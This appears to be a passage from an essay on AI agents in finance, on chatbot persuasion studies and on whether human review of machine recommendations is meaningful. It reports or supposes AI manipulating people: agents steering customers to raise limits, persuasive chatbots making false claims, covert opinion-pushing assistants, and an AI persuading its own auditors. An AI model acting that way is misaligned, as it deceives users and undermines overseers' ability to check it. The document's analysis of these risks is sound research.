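At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that AIs will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation "without any need of human executives, shareholders, or trustees" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Many countries already treat companies as legal persons, which can own property and sue. Harari argued that this has been a legal fiction because humans make a company's decisions, whereas an AI could make its own. One of his examples was AIs inventing financial products so complex that humans would not know how to regulate them.

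Harari is often described as an opponent of legal personhood for AI. In the speech, he asked leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons and, if not, how they would stop it. But he also said that AIs are "obviously not persons", and most of his examples were warnings.

Refusing AI agents legal personhood would keep a human or a company behind every account, so a wronged customer would have someone to sue. It would not limit what an agent does with the money, because an agent can spend someone else's money without any legal status. It might not even keep humans in charge of companies. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law already lets people set up a firm whose founding agreement hands its decisions to software. The company would own the assets, but the software would control them.

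Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, took a different approach at another Davos session. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* reports that he wants governments to set binding safety standards for AI, as they do for other industries. The maker of a banking agent might then have to show that it is safe before selling it, as a drug company does. Such a standard would apply no matter who owned the account, and it fits well with a ban on AI personhood. But testing one agent at a time may miss what happens when thousands of them react to the same news.

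### The Bank of England looks for gaps

Central banks worry about that collective problem. On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) whether existing rules are enough. She said that nobody had designed them with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *AI View* (2026), described the speech as the announcement of a review of agentic AI on 1 July, but Breeden did not announce a formal inquiry. The Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient, according to Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

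Breeden suggested that regulators might need circuit breakers or kill switches to halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for a kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Such a switch would have Knight's problem on a larger scale, since officials would have to recognise the emergency in time and be willing to stop everyone's trading.

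Few firms have gone that far yet. In October, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that about 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. British finance therefore mostly uses agents as advisers, and for now the risk that they steer human decisions is more widespread there than the risk that they act alone.

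Customers' own agents could change this faster than the banks do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents might move deposits faster and leave less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a similar warning that month from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve.

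Suppose a bank has a million customers, each with an agent that may move up to €3,000 a day to wherever savings are safest. If a rumour spreads at midnight and all the agents respond, €3 billion could leave by instant payment before the bank's managers wake up, without any agent exceeding its limit. To prevent this, someone would have to limit or slow total withdrawals as well as each agent's. The Bank is studying related behaviour in Project Logos, which lets AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

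The FCA said in late November that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from others. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should also work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. It is still unsettled who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase.

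### What a ban could mean for an agent with money

A ban on autonomous decisions could take several forms, with very different effects on an AI agent that buys a household's groceries.

| Rule | What the agent could still do | When a human must judge |
|---|---|---|
| No machine may own assets | Anything the account holder permits | Not at all, under this rule |
| No machine may act beyond a set limit | Spend up to, say, €100 a week | When someone sets or raises the limit |
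| A human must set each mandate | Anything the instruction covers | Once for each mandate |
| A human must approve each payment | Fill the basket and wait | Every time |

Only the last rule depends on a human judging individual decisions. It works for a weekly shop, where the customer can read the basket before paying, though the customer may soon press "approve" out of habit. It fails for a trading firm that sends thousands of orders a second.

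A ban on ownership settles who is liable but hardly restrains the agent. Mandates restrain it only if they are specific, since even "look after my money" is an instruction from a human. A limit is the strongest of the three, provided that the bank enforces it. Knight had a limit, but it was not enforced on the firm's router. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the customer is relying on the agent to obey them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents.

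An agent can still steer the customer when the customer sets the spending limit. It might recommend raising its weekly budget to €300 because buying in bulk is cheaper, and the customer might agree without checking the calculation. Steering is easier to guard against here than at each payment, because the limit rarely changes and the decision doesn't have to be made within ten seconds. A bank could delay any increase until the next day and confirm it with the customer through a channel the agent cannot access.

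## How far chatbots change voters' minds

Critics fear that a chatbot could persuade a loan officer or a military analyst the same way an AI agent talks a customer into a bigger budget. The best-known evidence that chatbots can persuade people comes from politics. In December 2025, Nature and Science published two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots on the same day. Experiments in 2026 tested how far their results hold outside a survey.

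### Conversations about candidates

The Nature study, led by Hause Lin, covered elections in three countries. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew it would try to persuade them. After three rounds of messages, they gave their preference again on a 100-point scale.

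In conversations about policy, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of ordinary advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts.

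Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few had thought much about psychedelics. The people who knew least about politics were also the easiest to persuade.

In these studies, the share of participants who changed how they meant to vote was close to the average shift in points. The two can differ, because an average shift of 10 points may come from many people each moving a little. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in how they meant to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. People may not vote the way they say they will just after a conversation. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

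The researchers looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. When they stopped the chatbots from using facts, the chatbots became far less persuasive. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

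Participants heard reasons and found some of them convincing, so these results don't fit the idea that chatbots bypass people's reasoning. The false claims are harder to excuse, and Rand points out that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features make a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive chatbots shifted people's ratings by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation.

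| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (smaller open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The second model had learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's view most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A software supplier would therefore not need one of the most advanced models to build a persuasive assistant.

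Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made little difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

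The most persuasive models were also less accurate. GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective features would shift people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5. In those conditions the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

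The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If that is right, a rule requiring chatbots to tell the truth would protect people from false beliefs but might leave most of the chatbots' influence on voters intact.

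A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

### Models against advertisements and experts

The next experiments compared chatbots with the people and advertisements that already try to change minds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 in two surveys with 19,145 participants. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The comparison isn't quite fair to the advertisement, because a typical chat lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot.

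In the second survey, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 percentage points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues. A bank or army that buys an assistant may therefore also be unknowingly choosing how strongly it can sway staff.

The study also complicates the finding that facts persuade. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and it made no difference overall. A technique that works for one model may fail for another, so a regulator could not simply ban the most persuasive one.

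In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had a record of persuading others. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also helped choose the issues and were paid to research them.

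| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

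Speed explains most of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters. This result is hopeful for designers of assistants for loan officers, because a cap on length is easy to impose, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as a trained champion.

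Participants whose partner made many inaccurate claims were about as likely to feel that it had lied or made things up as those whose partner made few. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the humans had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

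### Signatures and donations

People can change their opinions without acting on them, so in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what 14,779 British adults did. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, using their name and email address. Those whom the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

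The study of expert persuaders included a similar test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

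The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first petition experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which tested eight strategies, it was 0.18. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. The strategy that was best at getting signatures combined all the others and raised the share by 23.7 points. With only eight strategies, and such small differences between their effects on signing, the second experiment was unlikely to detect a modest correlation. The safer conclusion is that attitude scores alone are not enough to predict behaviour.

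The AI's effect on attitudes was strongest among people who had not supported the petition. Its effect on signing was strongest among those who already had, where it prompted people to act on a view they held rather than changing their minds.

That distinction applies to an officer too, since approving a strike or refusing a loan is an action. An assistant might lead an officer to sign without changing their view of the case. Similarly, in Green and Chen's lending experiment, people who saw a risk score became less willing to lend at the same estimated risk.

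### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these studies paid people to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it quietly pushes an opinion. They built an assistant with web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

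Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the assistant argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally over the next eight weeks. The other two groups used a normal assistant, and at the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

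The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing by it lets researchers compare shifts on different scales:

shift in standard deviations = (average with persuasion − average without) ÷ standard deviation

One standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points on the five-point scale, so the covert argument moved people by about 0.05 points and the open conversation by about 0.49. If opinions followed a bell curve, the open conversation's shift of 0.36 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population past 64% of it. The covert argument's shift of 0.034 would take them past 51%. The researchers also treated one survey item, on paying everyone $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot. The open conversation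 would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert argument would have changed it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Basic income seldom came up, which explains part of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every participant's home screen. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. Other estimates from the study show that this rarity doesn't explain the whole gap.

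| Who the estimate covers | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| Those who received the covert argument | 0.068 |
| Those who received it and had an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Everyone assigned the open conversation | 0.36 |

The second row corrects for rarity. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving the argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided 0.034 by 0.51. The third row partly corrects for fading, because the open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. The third row is only a rough guide, because people ended up in it through what they chose to talk about.

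The remaining explanation is probably that the arguments themselves differed. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words and were part of an answer about something else. The open chatbot used 212 words and stayed on the subject. Repetition didn't make up for this. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

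The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed users harder would probably lose more customers, but bank employees can't so easily switch from software their employer has chosen.

The experiment could overstate or understate how far chatbots change voters' minds. The researchers picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier, and paid people to use the assistant often. But they changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

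### What the midterms can show

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters were also using chatbots outside experiments. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some asked AI to research their ballot or even help them choose a candidate. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question.

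Such conversations are a tiny part of chatbot use. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May, roughly as much as home furnishing. The share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice, or about 0.015% of all conversations. Similarly, an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations in late September.

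Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project studied ChatGPT's answers in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the vote, 160 users in five states put the same questions to their own accounts, both with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The results are preliminary, and the researchers used two AI models to judge the slant.

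That tilt would tend to confirm what people already think, whereas the persuasion experiments mostly tested attempts to change it. An assistant might similarly reinforce a loan officer's distrust if it learned which applicants the officer tends to distrust and stressed the evidence against those applicants.

McQue's (2026) NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found chatbots getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The Princeton figures suggest that ChatGPT seldom recommends a candidate outright, though other chatbots may differ. Wrong facts may be the more practical danger, since someone who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot can lose their vote even if the chatbot doesn't change their mind.

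Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. But no published trial seems to have measured how such conversations changed votes in the midterms. A campaign could run one by choosing at random which voters to text. Official records would then show who voted, but the campaign would need a survey to learn whom they voted for.

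Without such a trial, the size of the effect depends mostly on how many people chatbots reach:

votes changed = voters × share who have a persuasive conversation × share of those who switch

A weak influence with a wide reach might change more votes than a strong one that reaches few people. Suppose a campaign in a state with a million voters gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 4% of those switch. That changes 800 votes. Now suppose 40% of the voters use a popular assistant that covertly favours one side, and only 1% of those switch. That changes 4,000 votes. These figures are invented, and the field experiment can't rule out that covert argument has no effect on votes.

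### What carries over to an officer or a loan clerk

None of the voting studies measures oversight, because the participants weren't checking a machine's work and nobody held them responsible for their answers. Anyone who cites these experiments as evidence against human control has to argue that the results also apply to people who oversee machines, and there are good reasons for and against that view.

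One reason to expect them to carry over is that the main obstacle in the field experiment, that voters rarely raise basic income with a chatbot, disappears at work. A clerk with forty files has to consult the system forty times a day. Velez and colleagues also ran a side test closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which for half of them described it more favorably than a balanced answer would. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about half the effect of open persuasion, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

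Persuasion fades with time, but that doesn't help the clerk either. A voter who talks to a chatbot in September has weeks to hear the other side before election day, whereas the clerk may sign the letter two minutes after reading the assistant's summary, when its influence is strongest.

Officers and clerks also rely on these systems for things they can't easily check, such as the overall meaning of a thousand intercepted messages. In the experiments, the least informed people were the easiest to persuade, and listeners couldn't tell which claims were false. People who use a system that is usually right have a further reason to believe its mistakes.

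The election studies show the effect of argument, but most scoring systems don't give arguments. The persuasive chatbots made dozens of claims in a conversation, while a credit score is a single claim. Persuasion also seems to work without special trust in machines. Waldron describes a related study in which an AI's arguments made people doubt conspiracy theories even when they thought the AI was a human expert. Automation bias depends on trust in the machine, so experiments on persuasion by argument can't show how readily a clerk defers to a score that comes without reasons.

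Officers and clerks are also trained and accountable, and they decide questions of fact. A payslip or a satellite photograph can settle a dispute about a loan or a target, but a voter cannot look up whether Harris would make a better president than Trump. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's lending experiment rejected the software's clearest advice almost half the time. The chatbots in the persuasion studies were instructed to argue for one side. Ordinary decision aids have no such instructions, although a supplier could give one a hidden aim, as in the experiment on financial choices.

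The results therefore apply best to assistants that write. A language model that summarises intelligence reports or drafts a credit assessment selects facts and builds an argument from them, even if nobody told it to persuade. It can also answer the officer's doubts at greater length than any colleague could. For a list like Lavender's, which gave each person a number, the election studies add almost nothing to the critics' case. The older experiments on automation bias are much better evidence there.

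Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with aims its makers did not intend might persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this. A direct test would give working loan officers or intelligence analysts past cases with known outcomes. Some would get only a score, some a short written summary and some an assistant they could question, and the system would recommend the wrong answer in a fifth of the cases. Comparing how often each group accepted the wrong answers would show whether people find it harder to overrule an assistant they can question than a score.

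## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a workable rule needs

In most of the cases so far, someone has the formal power to reject a machine's recommendation, but the conditions in which people use that power differ widely.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence besides the machine's output | Do mistakes come to light? | Does the system argue? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
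| Patriot crew, 2003 | About a minute | Almost none | Yes | No | Allied aircrew |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes | Correct data on consoles that few people read | Yes | No | Airline passengers |
| Lavender in Gaza | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Raw intelligence that officers didn't have to open | Seldom | No | People in Gaza |
| School in Minab | Months, then a rush | Satellite images, business listings | Yes, through reporters and investigators | Unknown | Pupils and teachers |
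| Credit scores | Minutes to days | Payslips, the applicant's own account | Bad loans do, wrongful refusals hardly ever | No, though an assistant that writes can | Applicants, and lenders when loans fail |
| Trading and instant payments | Seconds or less | None that anyone could use in time | Usually within hours | No | Firms and their customers |
| Voters and chatbots | Days or weeks | News, friends, rival campaigns | Often there is no agreed right answer | Yes | The whole electorate |

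Lack of time explains less than the critics suggest. Planners had months to check the school in Minab, and the officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds on a name because the army required no more. Independent evidence seems to matter more, if someone looks at it.

Who bears the harm, shown in the last column, affects how hard an organisation tries to prevent mistakes. Knight Capital lost its own money, so every rival had an obvious reason to check its own controls. A bank loses little when it refuses a good customer, and an army that bombs the wrong house may never establish who was inside. In both cases the harm falls on outsiders, who can't make the organisation pay for more careful review.

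### How strongly does advice pull?

The critics' second premise, that a machine's output strongly shapes the human decision, holds in only some settings. Students in Skitka's flight simulator followed about 65% of the computer's wrong instructions, and people in the imaginary drone task reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when a robot disagreed. But West Point cadets went along with a wrong AI in only about 8% of rounds, and the European bankers and recruiters followed even the software's clearest advice only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

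Doctors fall in between. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical datasets in which clinicians first diagnosed a case alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Their counts imply that when clinicians were right at first and the AI's suggestion was wrong, they gave up the correct diagnosis in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the study.

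These percentages measure slightly different things, but the machines swayed people least when they had formed their own view and could still see the evidence for it. They swayed people much more when the evidence had disappeared, as in the drone task, or when people had stopped looking at it, as in the simulator. Lavender's users, if their account is right, didn't form their own view or open the intelligence.

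Participants in all of these experiments saw the full set of aircraft, applicants or scans. An intelligence officer with a ranked list sees only the cases the software chose, so the experiments probably understate how much software steers the people who select targets.

### What review does to the number of mistakes

According to the critics' third premise, a decision that a machine has shaped in this way is no real check on the machine. When the decision is a simple yes or no, arithmetic can test part of this claim. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the share of those wrong ones that the human rejects, and f the share of right ones that the human rejects. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no recommendation produces the right answer, and rejecting a right one produces a mistake, so:

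share of final decisions that are wrong = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the mistakes the human lets through, and the second is the mistakes the human adds. Without any review the share would be e. Review therefore reduces mistakes only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a loan officer rejects 30% of the software's wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones, and works through 1,000 files.

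| | Software wrong in 10% of cases | Software wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes the officer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Mistakes the officer adds | 18 | about 20 |
| Mistakes after review | 88 | about 34 |

The officer is equally good in both columns. With the weaker software the review removes 12 mistakes, and with the better software it adds about 14. The review breaks even when the software's error rate is e = f ÷ (d + f), which here is 6.25%. Below that rate, the bank would make fewer mistakes by letting the software decide alone.

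In practice d probably falls as software improves, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a laboratory search task published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. An officer who sees two wrong recommendations in a hundred files may therefore catch a smaller share of them than one who sees ten.

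A review is a useful check only if the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones (d > f). A reviewer who rejects both equally often makes the results worse if the machine is right more than half the time.

### When the two kinds of mistake differ in cost

Counting mistakes treats them all as equal, which is often unreasonable. Suppose the software only ever recommends strikes, and the officer can only approve a strike or withhold it. Letting a wrong recommendation through may kill a family. Rejecting a right one leaves an enemy vehicle where it is, and the army can often strike it the next day. If W is the harm of a wrongful strike and L the cost of withholding a lawful one, review is worthwhile when:

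e × d × W > (1 − e) × f × L

With the better software in the table, the officer prevents 6 wrongful strikes and holds back about 20 lawful ones per 1,000 recommendations. The review increases the total number of mistakes, but it is still worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 3.3 times as bad as withholding a lawful one. Most people would put the ratio far higher when civilians are in the building.

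Air defence can reverse this. If a crew withholds fire from a real missile, the missile may hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard, and the crew won't get a second chance. An officer with the same d and f could help when reviewing a target list but be dangerous at a missile console, which is a good reason for a law to treat the two uses separately.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Campagner and colleagues proved a general version of the condition under which review helps, and their medical data provide estimates of d and f among professionals. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

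| What the clinicians examined | AI wrong | Wrong advice rejected (d) | Right advice rejected (f) | Final answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% |
| Heart traces | 30% | 29% | 17% | 34% |
| Videos of possible bowel bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 22% |
| Videos of the small bowel | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% |
| Spine X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 12% |
| Videos of ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 16% |
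| Videos of bowel lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 20% |

Human review beat the AI alone in the last three rows. The radiologists who read knee scans caught two-thirds of the AI's errors but still made the results worse, because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers.

The paper attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the counts suggest that the clinicians were too stubborn, the opposite of what critics of human review usually fear. In all four studies where review failed, clinicians stuck to a wrong diagnosis against good advice at least five times as often as they abandoned a right one for bad advice. Having to answer first may have contributed to this. Most of the studies used a simulated AI, and clinicians might learn to judge a real one better over time.

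*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review that combined 106 experiments, found similar results. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better alone, the pair did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI, but when the human was better alone, the pair did better than either.

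One set of experiments in that review used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate and people alone were 55% accurate. Together they were 69% accurate, so giving humans the final say lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

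The loss seems to persist with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's update of the 2024 review, covers 420 newer papers on generative AI and found the loss again. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, however, that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

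The critics are right that giving a human the last word often makes a good machine's decisions worse. But the experiments also show that people usually decide better with a machine's advice than without it, so a law that banned the advice too would probably increase mistakes.

Human review can help a great deal when the machine is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency once used software that accused people of fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of the accusations made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap, and a 44% error rate is still scandalous.

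### When does influence defeat a decision?

A machine's influence on the reviewer is not enough reason to reject a review that reduces mistakes. Some critics would object to the influence itself, but that objection would also apply to almost every decision in public life. Newspapers and advertisements influence voters, barristers influence judges, and generals depend on staff who decide which reports reach them. Nobody annuls an election because one party had better arguments, and judges would decide worse without hearing arguments.

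Influence defeats a human's decision only when the human lacks something needed to make it. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, suggest that a human can fairly answer for a decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. A reviewer who lacks one of these isn't deciding in a way that should reassure the person affected. Deception has the same effect because it corrupts the reviewer's information.

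The Patriot crew lacked independent information, so extra care wouldn't have helped them much. A bank employee who had to approve instant payments would lack time. The loan officer with forty files also lacks time, but her bank created that shortage and could end it.

A lack of power can be harder to see from outside. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, examines arrangements in which a human only appears to be involved. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the problem with a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only say that the computer won't allow a request. An employee may also have power on paper but not in practice. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), oversight is real only if people can override the system without harming their careers. Overriding it could harm them, for example, in a workplace that rewards people for the number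 of cases they close.

Deception is the clearest case. The loan manager whose software secretly corrects for his leniency has a full file, plenty of time and the right to refuse, but he isn't deciding on the real risk because the software shows him a false number.

If their account is accurate, Lavender's users made no real decision about most of the names by this test. They had the authority to reject a name but not the time, and the army didn't require them to look at the information. Voters who talk to a chatbot usually pass the test, because they have weeks to think and plenty of other sources, and no one can punish them for ignoring the advice. They may fail it when the chatbot makes false claims, which people in the experiments were poor at noticing.

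So the third premise is true of some workplaces and false of others. Defenders of bans can accept it for Lavender and deny it for a bank that gives officers an hour for each difficult file, but they can't use the signature on a decision to prove which kind of workplace it came from.

### Control without a click

Philosophers have tried to define control without depending on who presses the button. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that someone who designed or used the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

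Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. Suppose a commander confines a drone to one valley because there is a village in the next. The commander's reason still determines where the drone flies when nobody is watching it. An operator who approves forty strikes in forty minutes has much less control, because the strikes would go ahead regardless of any reasons against them.

Tracing helps to explain what went wrong in Minab. Many people took part, but the analyst who had spotted the school wasn't approving targets, so no one both knew about the school and had the authority to approve targets.

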